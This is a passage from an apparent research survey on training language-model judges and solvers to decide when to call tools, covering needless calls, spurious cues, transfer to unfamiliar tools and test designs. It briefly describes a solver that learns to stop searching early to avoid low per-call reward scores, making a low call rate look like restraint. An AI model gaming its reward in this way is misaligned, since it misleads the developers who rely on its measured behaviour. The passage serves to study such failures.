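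Most of the Toolathlon gain must therefore come from something else. Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training and found that the solver ordered its steps better, applied conditions such as a 30-day window more consistently, and wrote more complete replies. These improvements in planning, reasoning and presentation would help a judge that has to check a long list of requirements, but they are not evidence that the solver got better at deciding whether to call a tool.

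The solver also became more reliable. Over three runs, the number of Toolathlon tasks it solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, and the number it solved every time rose from 10 to 19. Average turns per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues interpret the extra turns as more thorough checking, but they don't report how many calls were useful, and the extra turns could equally have gone to repeated searches.

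The paper reports results by task category only for the trained solver, so they don't show where the improvement occurred. It also attributes the transfer to the realism of CoreCraft but includes no comparison with training in a simpler environment.

CoreCraft probably taught the solver little about when *not* to call a tool. Customer orders are stored in a database and can't be worked out by reasoning, so the chance of success without a tool is close to zero on most tasks. A judge usually has the prompt and both answers, and can often reach a verdict without a tool. CoreCraft may be more useful for teaching judges when to stop searching. In one of its tasks, GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders in November, using a search tool that returned at most ten results per call. The search returned exactly ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and GPT-5.2 treated the list as complete.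 A judge checking a claimed total could make the same mistake. Mehta and colleagues do not report whether training made this mistake less common.

### Needless calls after training

Studies from 2026 are less favourable about how well solvers learn when to call tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) classed a school word problem as easy for a solver if the solver got at least half of its attempts right without tools, and as hard otherwise. Four solvers trained with reinforcement learning to use code averaged 1.42 calls on easy problems and 1.57 on hard ones. One of them, ReTool-32B, made slightly more calls on easy problems than on hard ones, and its accuracy on the easy problems fell from 98.1% without tools to 91.8% with them.

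Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact. Zeng and colleagues apparently used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. Some problems would then count as easy only because the solver had been lucky, and accuracy on them would drop in a new set of attempts. Another experiment, with 1,024 attempts per problem, largely avoids this. Qwen3-8B, which had no training of this kind, did worse with tools on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without them. It still averaged 2.2 tool calls on the problems it almost always got right.

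Rewarding only the final answer made a 7B solver call tools more often, raising its average on competition problems from 2.2 rounds of calls to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call for correct answers, and the solver's calls came to depend much more on the problem set. It averaged 0.3 rounds on the school problems and about 2.4 on the competition ones, compared with 2.2 and about 6.6 under the old reward. Accuracy stayed the same on the school problems and fell by about four points on one competition set. This is encouraging for judges, since a small uniform penalty was enough to make the solver skip most calls on easy problems. But school and competition problems also look different, so the solver may have learned to recognise the two types without estimating its own chance of error.

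All of these experiments used mathematics tasks. Outside mathematics, Zeng and colleagues report results from BFCL's test of irrelevant tools, which Mehta and colleagues left out. None of the functions available in this test can help, so the right response is to make no call. Leading models averaged 80.2% correct and open models 62.5%. The models were not all trained the same way, so these results show that needless calling is common but don't link it to a particular training method.

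A solver can also learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B solver on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is. Every factual question included a label that looked like a web-index reference, and none of the mathematics problems did. When they added the label to school word problems after training, the solver searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so anyone checking only the answers would have missed most of the change in tool use.

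The label's effect depended on how closely it correlated with the useful tool. With a different cue, an instruction about answer format, the solver made many needless searches when at least 80% of the cue's appearances were on factual questions, but almost none at 70%. Cues that suggested code had little effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematics problems, perhaps because the solver had made little progress on mathematics. Each condition had only one short run of 30 updates, so the threshold between 70% and 80% is a rough guide. Judges could also learn to make needless tool calls if their training data links a tool to a feature of the prompt, as TIR-Judge's templates may have done.

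Yang and colleagues removed the effect by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified as unnecessary. Searches on the labelled mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less. The published figures for this reward cover only mathematics problems, so the solver may have stopped searching altogether. GPT-5 Nano also classified calls by whether a competent model would need the tool, while the expected-gain rule depends on whether this particular solver needs it.

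Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, tried to remove needless calls from the training transcripts of solvers with image tools. They kept a transcript only if seeing the tool results gave a fixed model at least one more correct answer in four attempts. This estimates the tool's gain directly and is a better filter than a correct final answer, but it is noisy with only four attempts. If the fixed model is right half the time with or without the tool results, a useless transcript that reaches this stage still passes about half the time. Like ARM-Thinker's filter, this one also removes questions that could teach a solver to skip a call.

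The same paper tested two earlier solvers with image tools, Thyme and DeepEyes V2, and their skills transferred badly. Both were better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from, at finding small details in pictures, scoring 39.2% and 31.8% against its 28.3%. But at rebuilding a web page from a picture, they scored 14.3 and 2.4 out of 100, while the starting model scored 23.1 without tools. These scores don't show whether the solvers made bad tool calls or had become worse at writing web pages. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on one family of visual puzzles and tests them on others, found that a model can learn a default strategy that is wrong for the new task. Its puzzles don't test tool calling as such, so this kind of failure may have nothing to do with tools.

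Gains can also vanish when the software around the solver changes along with the task. In *CoTrace* (2026), a solver that works through a computer's command line completed 10 to 12 more tasks on one benchmark after training. On another benchmark of 89 tasks, where a different program passed the solver's commands to the computer, the solver trained by imitation completed 18.3 tasks on average and the untrained one 18.7. After further training by reinforcement learning, it completed only about one more task than the untrained solver. On a set of software repairs, though, the version trained by reinforcement learning beat its starting model under both of the programs tested. Because the first two benchmarks differed in both tasks and program, comparing them can't show which change removed the gains.

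## Solvers that meet unfamiliar tools or changed interfaces

No known test has required a trained judge to use a tool absent from its training, or a familiar tool with a new interface. *AJ-Bench* (2026) comes closest, but its judges are general language models that work from instructions and have no training as judges. *AJ-Bench* ran them in two frameworks, the software that runs the loop of tool calls and results. One framework lets the judge organise its own reasoning, and the other makes it write out its reasoning and action at every step. The results varied, but in both frameworks the judges with tools beat judges that only read the text.

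*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score each tool call that a solver makes. On a set of questions the reward model had not trained on, using it to pick the best of five attempts at each question raised the solver's accuracy from 11.7% to 17.7%. Perfect selection would have given 20.3%. But this reward model only grades searches and does not run them itself, so most of the evidence on unfamiliar tools comes from solvers.

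### Reading a description or recalling a call

A language model can copy a tool's name and arguments from the description in its prompt, or recall them from training. A calling policy that reads the description has the form $\pi(a \mid q, d)$, where $q$ is the question, $d$ is the tool's description and $a$ is the call. If $d$ is the same in every training episode, a policy that ignores it, $\pi(a \mid q)$, can write the same calls and earn the same reward, so training does not reward reading the description. When the description changes between episodes and the correct call changes with it, a policy that ignores the description must get some calls wrong.

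In an invented example, a judge is trained with a tool called `web_search`, which takes only a query. Its developers then replace the tool with `find_pages`, which also requires a date in a field called `after`. According to its description, the new tool returns pages published on or after that date. The judge must compare two answers to the question of whether Notre-Dame in Paris has reopened since the fire of April 2019. One answer correctly says it reopened in December 2024, and the other says it is still closed.

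| How the judge writes the call | The call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the old call | `web_search("Notre-Dame reopened")` | Error: unknown tool |
| Copies the new name, keeps the old argument | `find_pages(query="Notre-Dame reopened")` | Error: `after` is missing |
| Fills in the date of the fire | `find_pages(query="Notre-Dame reopened", after="2019-04-15")` | Mostly reports of the fire and plans for rebuilding |
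| Works out what the date is for | `find_pages(query="Notre-Dame reopened", after="2025-01-01")` | Pages about the open cathedral |

After either error, even a judge that never read the description may succeed with one more call. The call with the date of the fire produces no error, and the pages it returns seem to support the wrong answer. A judge can avoid the errors by copying names from the description, but it must understand what the field does to choose a useful date.

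### Imitation and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar functions

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) included some of this variation in the training data for *ToolRL*. They trained four small solvers on 4,000 examples, 1,000 of which had random tool and argument names. Solvers can't recall those names from memory, because they appear only in the description. Another 2,000 examples came from a data set that teaches solvers when to call a tool and when to reply directly.

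Their reward compares the solver's call with a recorded correct one and gives partial credit for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values. With $R_{\max}$ for the points earned under the best matching of calls, and $S_{\max}$ for the points available, it is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\,\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3,$$

which runs from −3 to 3, and a correctly formatted output adds 1. In the Notre-Dame example there are four points available: one for the name, one for the argument names and one for each of the two values. The old `web_search` call, if its text counts as the `query` argument, earns 1.5 points and a reward of −0.75. The new name without the date earns 2.5 points and a reward of 0.75, and the complete call earns 3. A solver that copies part of the description is thus already better off than one that copies none of it.

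Qian and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the same 4,000 training examples. BFCL and API-Bank test whether a solver picks the right functions from a list and fills in their arguments correctly. Bamboogle has questions that take several facts to answer, and the solver gets a web search tool, a setting absent from training. Each cell gives percent accuracy for the untrained model, imitation and reinforcement learning, in that order.

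| Solver | BFCL, all parts | API-Bank | Bamboogle | BFCL, irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 / 40.7 / 46.2 | 30.7 / 47.1 / 63.2 | 20.8 / 23.2 / 44.0 | 82.5 / 71.3 / 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 / 42.0 / 53.0 | 51.6 / 50.9 / 67.0 | 52.0 / 49.6 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 75.1 / 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 / 36.5 / 58.4 | 62.5 / 47.1 / 64.7 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 72.0 | 62.7 / 72.3 / 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 / 44.2 / 44.1 | 40.5 / 43.9 / 59.1 | 34.4 / 48.8 / 52.0 | 66.1 / 78.3 / 62.2 |

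Reinforcement learning beat imitation in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the first three columns of scores, and the exception, Llama on BFCL, was nearly a tie. The size of the lead is harder to trust. The Bamboogle percentages all fit a set of 125 questions, which would mean the 7B solver answered 87 correctly before training, 90 after reinforcement learning and 38 after imitation. Most of that gap comes from the drop after imitation, and a drop that large may be due to a badly tuned run. The published figures also appear to contain a copying error, because six of the seven BFCL scores are identical for the 3B and 7B solvers that imitated a smaller set of 400 examples.

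The last column, where the right response is to make no call, is the most direct test of whether a solver has learned when to call. Qian and colleagues present this as a new goal that their method handles well, and illustrate it with Qwen2.5-3B. The 7B solver also improved, but the 1.5B solver and Llama were worse at refusing irrelevant tools after reinforcement learning than after imitation or before any training. The untrained 1.5B model's 82.5% overstates its judgment, because a model that can barely write a call will seldom make a needless one. That doesn't explain Llama's drop from 78.3% after imitation to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning generally helped the solvers fill in unfamiliar functions, but it helped only two of the four decide against a call.

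In another experiment, reward during training was a poor guide to transfer. Qian and colleagues gave the 3B solver 400 examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. It earned more reward in training than the solver that started without them, but scored lower on all three benchmarks, including 46.4% against 53.0% on BFCL. They suspect that it had memorised patterns from the examples, as one would expect if recalled calls and copied calls earn the same reward on familiar tools. The comparisons can't show how much the random names helped, because all the trained solvers drew on the same mixed data.

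### Trying a tool before relying on it

Tool-Zero, another reinforcement learning method from 2025, also rewards a solver for matching recorded calls. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* that such rewards discourage a solver from experimenting. Their own solver, ToolMaster, learns to test a tool before using it. It first imitated up to 1,500 transcripts in which a larger model tried the available tools and then solved the task, correcting itself along the way. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 800 tasks, with one point for the right format, one for a right answer and no penalty for making calls.

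In one published example, the question is how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. ToolMaster tried the name-extracting tool on both women's names and saw that it worked. It then looked up the sibling, Tom Hood, extracted "Tom", and counted four letters in "Lori" and three in "Tom". The solver trained with Qian and colleagues' method called a family-tree tool with an argument named `output_format`, which the tool rejected. It dropped the argument, but later gave it to a second family-tree tool, got the same error, and eventually gave up. Repeating an argument that neither tool accepts looks much more like recalling a habit from training than reading the tools' descriptions, though Gao and colleagues chose the example to support their argument.

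Gao and colleagues tested the solvers on two benchmarks outside the training domain. One has more than 50 functions for a film database, and in the other each answer depends on a chain of calls. The table gives accuracy in percent. They ran Qian and colleagues' method only on the older 7B model.

| Solver | Films, Qwen2.5-7B | Chains, Qwen2.5-7B | Films, Qwen3-8B | Chains, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
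| Untrained | 69.0 | 16.7 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Imitation of successful transcripts | 65.0 | 27.4 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 67.0 | 32.5 | – | – |
| ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 45.0 |

Imitation made both models worse on the film database. ToolMaster helped the older model a great deal, but the newer one gained only three points on films. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests that the test has about 100 questions. If so, a three-point gain could easily be chance. A newer model may already be able to handle unfamiliar tools, so large gains on Qwen2.5 may not carry over to current judges.

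The most useful experiment groups the test tools in the chain benchmark by their similarity to the training tools. Gao and colleagues converted each tool's documentation into a numerical representation of its meaning, compared the test tools with the training tools, and split the test tools into low, medium and high similarity groups. A tool that extracts the first letter of a string scored 0.56 against a training tool that returns random words with a given beginning, so it went in the low group. Pairs with nearly the same purpose scored about 0.86. The baseline was the same solver trained on ordinary successful transcripts, without the trials.

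Gao and colleagues then sampled 330 questions that each need tools from all three groups. The baseline called the high-similarity tools more often than the others, while ToolMaster called the groups about equally often. ToolMaster's lead in accuracy was larger on questions that need at least one low-similarity tool than on questions that need only high-similarity ones. The paper reports these results only in charts, without exact values. Even so, this is the most direct sign in the solver literature that ordinary training biases a model towards tools like those it was trained on. A judge trained mostly with a search engine may likewise keep searching after its developers add a more suitable tool.

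ToolMaster's even use of the groups could also come from trying every available tool once. Gao and colleagues' measure of tool selection can't rule this out, because it counts the share of required tools that the solver called and ignores extra calls. On a third benchmark, ToolMaster averaged 5.8 calls per task, against 2.7 for the untrained model. Its calls don't look random, though, since the solver that only imitated successful transcripts averaged 5.2. The experiment supports the claim that trials help a solver *use* an unfamiliar tool, but it includes no questions where the solver should call no tools.

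Documentation similarity is also a poor measure of interface changes. Two search engines with nearly the same description would count as very similar even if one requires a date and the other rejects it.

Gao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues disagree about whether imitation helps. In ToolMaster's training, dropping the imitation stage lowered accuracy on the third benchmark from 66.4% to 58.5%, while imitating ordinary transcripts before reinforcement learning gave 61.5%. But that benchmark draws on the same collection of tools as the training data. Calls recalled from training work well on familiar tools, so imitation could help there and still hurt on unfamiliar ones. The kind of transcript probably matters too, since one that tests a tool first teaches a procedure that applies to any tool.

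Trials could solve a problem specific to deciding when to call a tool. The expected-gain rule needs $p_1$, the chance of a correct verdict with the tool, but Wu and colleagues found that a description did not consistently improve estimates of whether a call would help. A trial shows what the tool returns. ToolMaster repeats its trials on every question, which adds a large penalty if each call is charged 0.05. A judge grades thousands of items with the same few tools, so its developers could let it try each tool once and keep notes in its prompt. Spread over 1,000 items, the penalty for one trial would be 0.00005 per item.

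Gao and colleagues warn that trying out a tool is risky when the tool changes data. There is little risk for a judge with a calculator or a search engine, but a judge that works inside the same software as the solver it is grading could alter the evidence during a trial.

### From a search engine to Python

Ma and colleagues claim that solvers trained with their reward model adapt flexibly to unseen tools. They built the reward model using labels from a larger model, which marked each of the solvers' searches as necessary or not and as well written or not. A call counts as good only if it is both necessary and well written. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 transcripts and judged the labels 89% accurate on each criterion. During reinforcement learning, the solver earns the usual reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus the reward model's score for each call multiplied by a small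 weight.

In the transfer test, solvers that had learned to search for answers to factual questions received a Python interpreter and mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent for two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

| Reward during search training | MATH500 | Olympiad | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, final answer only | 50.4 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| PPO, with scores for each call | 54.2 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
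| GRPO, final answer only | 52.8 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| GRPO, with scores for each call | 56.6 | 27.7 | 35.0 |

Scoring each call helped in all six comparisons, so the effect is probably real but small. On MATH500, the gain is 19 problems out of 500 with either algorithm. Ma and colleagues report average gains over the three tests of 2.8 points for PPO and 4.6 for GRPO, but these averages give AMC23 as much weight as MATH500, and AMC23's scores are consistent with a set of 40 problems.

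The table lacks the untrained model, so it can't show whether search training helped with Python. The training could even have hurt, with the call scores limiting the harm. The table also lacks a run without Python, so the extra correct answers may not come from better programs. Python is also not really an unseen tool for Qwen2.5, which, like any general language model, was trained on a lot of code before this training began. The subject changed along with the tool, and so did the call format, from a query between search markers to a complete script. A judge that had to switch from a search engine to running code would face the same changes, and a drop in its accuracy would be just as hard to explain.

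Ma and colleagues' other experiments show how the reward affected the solver's calling policy, but they used only the training tool. When the reward model scored only whether a search was well written, the 3B solver averaged between 3.93 and 3.99 searches per question on each of seven question sets. When the score also required the search to be necessary, the number of searches varied with the kind of question. The solver averaged about 2.4 on the three sets of simpler questions and between 2.7 and 3.4 on the four sets that combine several facts. Average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.9%. These averages don't show whether, within a set, the solver searched less on questions it could answer from memory. The larger model's labels don't show this either, because they record whether a search made progress, not whether this solver needed it.

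Scoring individual calls can also teach a solver to stop searching early, whether or not it has found the answer. Under one way of comparing attempts in GRPO, later searches tended to score lower because they built on earlier mistakes, so the solver could avoid low scores by searching less. Comparing each search only with others at the same step reduced the problem. A solver that learns to stop early for a reason like this may well do the same with a new tool, and its low call rate would look like restraint.

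### More tools and more than one interface

Developers can also train on so many tools that solvers can't rely on recall as easily. *EnvSched* (2026) lists recent collections of simulated software for training solvers, with 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger commercial effort, in which Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, had access to 1,107 different tools across its general tool-use tasks, with an average of about 62 per task. A solver that linked each topic to one tool would do badly when choosing among 62, many of which do the same kind of work.

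Reflection AI also varied the interface. In half of the reinforcement learning episodes, the prompt listed every tool with its full specification. In the other half, the solver saw only three tools: one that lists the available tools, one that describes a chosen tool, and one that forwards calls and rejects unknown tool names. In those episodes, the solver had to look up a tool's argument format or remember it. Because the model trained on both interfaces, testing whether it transfers to a new one would require a third.

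Variety of this kind makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can memorise 1,107 argument formats, and it can learn two interfaces as two separate habits. The random names in Qian and colleagues' data are a stricter test because a model can't have memorised a new name. Reflection AI's account of the tool training includes no score on held-out tools. Topic and tool may also have remained partly linked, since the reinforcement learning tasks mostly involved business software while many of the demonstrations used consumer tools. The company's filters may have done more than tool variety to improve Beam's decisions about whether to call a tool. A grader removed demonstrations with useless or repeated calls, so Beam had fewer such calls to copy for any tool.

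Judges have a much smaller variety of tools to learn from. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, classified the tools of 34 judges by hand and found that code execution and search dominate. Even rewarding good tool choice may not help judges use new tools. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a judge to search text, adds credit for picking the correct tool when the verdict is right, but a judge that has learned to match each topic with a tool could earn that credit without reading a tool's description.

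Developers of a judge with only one search engine could still vary the tool's interface with little extra work. They could rename the tool in each training episode, reorder its arguments, or require a date in some episodes and omit that argument in others. The preference labels would stay valid, because which answer is better doesn't depend on the search tool's interface.

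## How to tell a decision to check from a memorised call pattern

Varying a tool's interface in training makes it harder for a judge to rely on memorised calls, but developers still need to test what the judge learned. Verdict accuracy is a poor test, because a judge that chooses its checks well and a judge that checks everything can have nearly the same score. Better tests are based on the judge's calls, and most need only a trained judge, some labelled items, and control over when the judge can use its tool.

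### Three runs of every item

Testers can run each item three ways. In the forbidden run the judge has no tool, in the forced run it must call one, and in the free run it decides whether to call one. The forbidden run estimates $p_0$ and the forced run estimates $p_1$, the two chances in the expected-gain rule. The free run shows which items the judge chose to check. Ding and colleagues did only the free and forbidden runs for ARM-Thinker.

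In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 items. A check raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 90% on 400 of them. On the other 600, it lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, perhaps because the judge sometimes relies on a badly written program. A perfect chooser calls the tool only on the 400. The judge under test calls it on 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. The last column subtracts 0.05 per call, the penalty used in earlier examples.

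| Calling policy | Calls | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Accuracy minus the cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 680 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Call on a random 60% | 600 | 758 | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| Always call | 1,000 | 810 | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| The judge under test | 600 | 812 | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Perfect chooser | 400 | 840 | 84.0% | 82.0% |

The judge gets two more verdicts right than it would by always calling, a difference far too small to detect with 1,000 items. Its call rates of 90% and 40% are easy to tell apart, since their 95% intervals extend only about 3 and 4 points either way. The judge also scores 5.4 points higher than random calling with the same number of calls, so it must be choosing its items with some skill.

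Wu and colleagues used seven general models as solvers in all three runs, on their 500 requests to describe people and things. The table gives scores out of 1, with the share of items on which the model searched the web in brackets. The column for random calls, which is not in the paper, shows what each model would score by searching equally often on randomly chosen items.

| Solver | Never search | Always search | Free choice | Random, same rate | Best in hindsight |
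|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen-3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
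| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

Scores alone don't show how often a model searches or how well it chooses which items to search on. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma3-27B both score 0.80 when they can choose whether to search, but Qwen3-30B-A3B searches on 56% of items and clearly beats random searching, while Gemma3-27B searches on nearly all of them. GPT-OSS-120B chooses which items to search on best of all, but it searches so rarely that it would do better if it always searched.

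The last column is too high a standard. Wu and colleagues computed it by taking the better of the two results on each item, and they describe it as an upper bound that no real policy could reach. Chance can inflate it a lot. In the invented example, with one forced and one forbidden run per item, at least one of the two is right 95% of the time in both groups, so choosing with hindsight would score 95%. Choosing by the true chances of being right would score 84%. To avoid this inflation, testers can run each item several times in each mode, then use half of the runs to sort the items and the other half to score them.

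### Which verdicts the tool changed

Paired runs can also show where a tool's contribution comes from. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared solvers with and without a tool for enlarging part of a picture, at 21 points in each solver's training, and divided the difference in performance into four parts. Call gain comes from items the solver got wrong without the tool and right after calling it, and call harm comes from the reverse. The other two parts are gains and harms on items where the tool was available but the solver didn't call it, so the only difference was the tool's description in the prompt.

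Each part is a product of three shares. For call gain,

$$\text{call gain} = P(\text{wrong alone}) \times P(\text{call} \mid \text{wrong alone}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{call, wrong alone}).$$

The middle share measures the calling policy, and the last measures how well the solver uses the tool. Across two models and six sets of picture questions, most of the improvement from training also appeared with the tool removed. Training reduced the errors that the tool caused, but did little to help the solvers use it to fix answers they got wrong without it. ARM-Thinker started from one of the same two models, and its results with its tools switched off fit this pattern.

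The method needs only paired runs and a record of calls, so it would work on any judge, but single runs would mislead more often because a judge choosing between two answers is often right by luck. If the tool's description had no effect on the invented judge's verdicts, single runs would show it calling on 71% of the items it got wrong without the tool and 55% of those it got right, which understates the real difference of 90% against 40%. They would also show a gain and a harm of 6.8 points each from the description, only because the two runs differed by chance. A second run with the tool forbidden would show how much of this is noise.

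### Items that cross topic with need

None of these runs can expose a habit if the topic of each test item already predicts whether a check helps. Testers need items in which topic and need vary separately:

| | A check adds little | A check adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | Which answer gives 40 − 15 correctly? | Which answer gives 48,713 × 9,067 correctly? |
| **Dialogue** | Which reply better comforts a friend who failed a driving test? | Which reply gives better advice about leaving a card debt unpaid? |

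In the last item, the user owes $4,000 at 2% a month and wants to leave the debt for two and a half years. One reply includes a warning that it will reach about $6,400, which ignores compound interest. The other gives the right figure, about $7,245. The item reads as personal advice, but judging the replies depends on a calculation.

Let $r$ be the judge's call rate in each of the four cells, with $A$ for arithmetic, $D$ for dialogue, 1 for items that need a check and 0 for items that don't. Two averages then summarise the policy:

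$$E_{\text{need}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{A1} - r_{A0}) + (r_{D1} - r_{D0})\big], \qquad E_{\text{topic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{A1} - r_{D1}) + (r_{A0} - r_{D0})\big].$$

A judge that follows the expected-gain rule perfectly scores 1 on need and 0 on topic, while one that runs the calculator on all arithmetic scores 0 on need and 1 on topic. Suppose a judge calls the calculator on 95% of hard sums, 80% of trivial ones, 35% of dialogues with a hidden calculation and 5% of the rest. Its need effect is 0.225 and its topic effect is 0.675, so it mostly follows a habit but shows some judgement. A judge can also learn to call the calculator whenever digits appear, so the test set should include dialogues full of dates and prices that don't affect the verdict.

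Two benchmarks from 2026 vary how much tasks on the same topic need tools, though they test models that solve tasks rather than reward models. One is When2Tool, introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, which has 18 kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. The tasks test calculation, knowledge, or the ability to follow a long procedure without error. Without tools, six general models averaged 69.4% on the easy versions and 15.5% on the hard ones. With tools available and no instruction about using them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

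*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives models 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. Some tasks need a tool, while control tasks offer the same tools but can be answered without them. The best of 19 models used tools cleanly on 86.33% of tasks. On the control tasks, the similarly sized Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 89 percentage points, because the Llama model tended to call a tool every time. Soni labels four failures separately: skipping a needed tool, ignoring its result, making up a result, and calling a tool unnecessarily. These labels would also apply to a judge's transcripts.

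Testers could turn both benchmarks into judging items by pairing a right answer with a wrong one for each task. They would have to measure again which tasks need a tool, since a judge may spot a wrong answer without being able to solve the problem. When2Tool's hard tasks also often look hard because they contain enormous numbers or invented places, and a judge could pass by reacting to these signs. The debt item is a stricter test because it looks like ordinary conversation.

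### A held-out tool and a renamed one

To test a judge on an unseen tool, developers have to leave one tool out of training. The test set should contain items that the new tool settles, items that a familiar tool settles, and items that need neither. A low score on the first kind could mean that the judge didn't call the new tool, called it badly, or misread the result. Another run, in which a tester writes a good call and the judge reads the result, helps separate these failures.

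In an invented example, a judge scores 50% on these items with tools forbidden, 60% with free choice, 75% when forced to call the new tool, and 90% when given the result of a call written by a tester. The judge reads results well, but loses 15 points by writing poor calls and another 15 by not calling the tool. Testers can also swap the descriptions of two held-out tools while keeping their names. If the judge still chooses tools by name, it isn't using the descriptions.

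Renaming a tool should not change which items a judge checks, so testers can measure how often its decision to call the tool is the same before and after the renaming. A judge's decisions vary a little between runs anyway, so two runs under the old name give a baseline. If the decisions agree on 88% of items between those two runs but only 70% after the renaming, the name was influencing the decision to check. Testers need to count errors in the first call separately.

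### Counting the fewest calls

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, instead of judging the choice on each item. It assumes that each question has a smallest number of calls with which a given model can answer it. One version of the training lowers the reward for a correct answer with each extra call. Another compares the number of calls with the smallest number seen so far in a correct attempt at the same question.

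On questions that people had typed into Google, a 7B solver trained with the first version averaged 1.04 searches, 68.3% fewer than the 3.28 of an ordinary solver. Accuracy hardly changed, at 44.6% against 44.9%, and productivity rose from 0.136 to 0.429. The trained solver was more accurate than the ordinary one on all five question sets absent from training. It averaged about 1.1 searches on the two sets of simpler questions and 1.8 to 1.9 on the three whose questions require combining several facts, so it searched more or less depending on the kind of question. A 3B solver lost about five points of accuracy on the Google questions and gained on none of the five new sets.

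Productivity, or correct verdicts per call, would be a bad measure for judges, because in the 1,000-item example a judge that calls on a single item and guesses on the rest would score about 680. It does rank always calling (0.81), the judge under test (1.35) and the perfect chooser (2.10) in the right order. A safer measure is the number of correct verdicts gained per call over the run with calls forbidden. That gives 0.13 for always calling, 0.22 for the judge and 0.40 for the perfect chooser. Testers should report it alongside accuracy, because a judge that makes ten good calls and then stops would also score 0.40.

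Training a judge to make the fewest calls is riskier than training a solver that way, because a judge is more likely to guess correctly without a call. The lucky guess then counts as the best attempt because it used the fewest calls, as happened between TIR-Judge-Zero's rounds of training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an item that needs a check and has an even chance of calling the tool in each. A judge that is right 50% of the time without the tool has a 90% chance of at least one correct verdict with no call, which sets the smallest number of calls among correct attempts to zero. For a solver that is right 5% of the time without the tool, the chance is 18%. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related objection that this minimum, used as the reference point, drifts as the model's policy changes.

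There is little other evidence on whether making fewer tool calls lowers accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy for Wang and colleagues' method. That matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' own results on a 30-problem competition, a difference of one problem.

A falling call rate doesn't by itself show that a solver has become selective. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a solver with image tools went from about 0.63 calls per item to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training, and the paper concludes that it had learned to be highly selective. But the rate would fall in the same way if the solver had nearly stopped using its tools, whether or not an item needed them. Counting successful calls doesn't settle the question either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that solvers that reasoned longer made fewer calls and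 that over 70% of those calls succeeded, but a needless call can also succeed.

### Verdict skill on unseen questions

Judges lose accuracy on new material even when they have no tools, so a lower score in a new domain doesn't necessarily mean that the calling policy failed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to train three models as judges without tools on olympiad-style mathematics problems. They compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to the training questions with their accuracy on unseen questions from the same source. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, with a median of about 4.7. It would probably fall further on a different subject.

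Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

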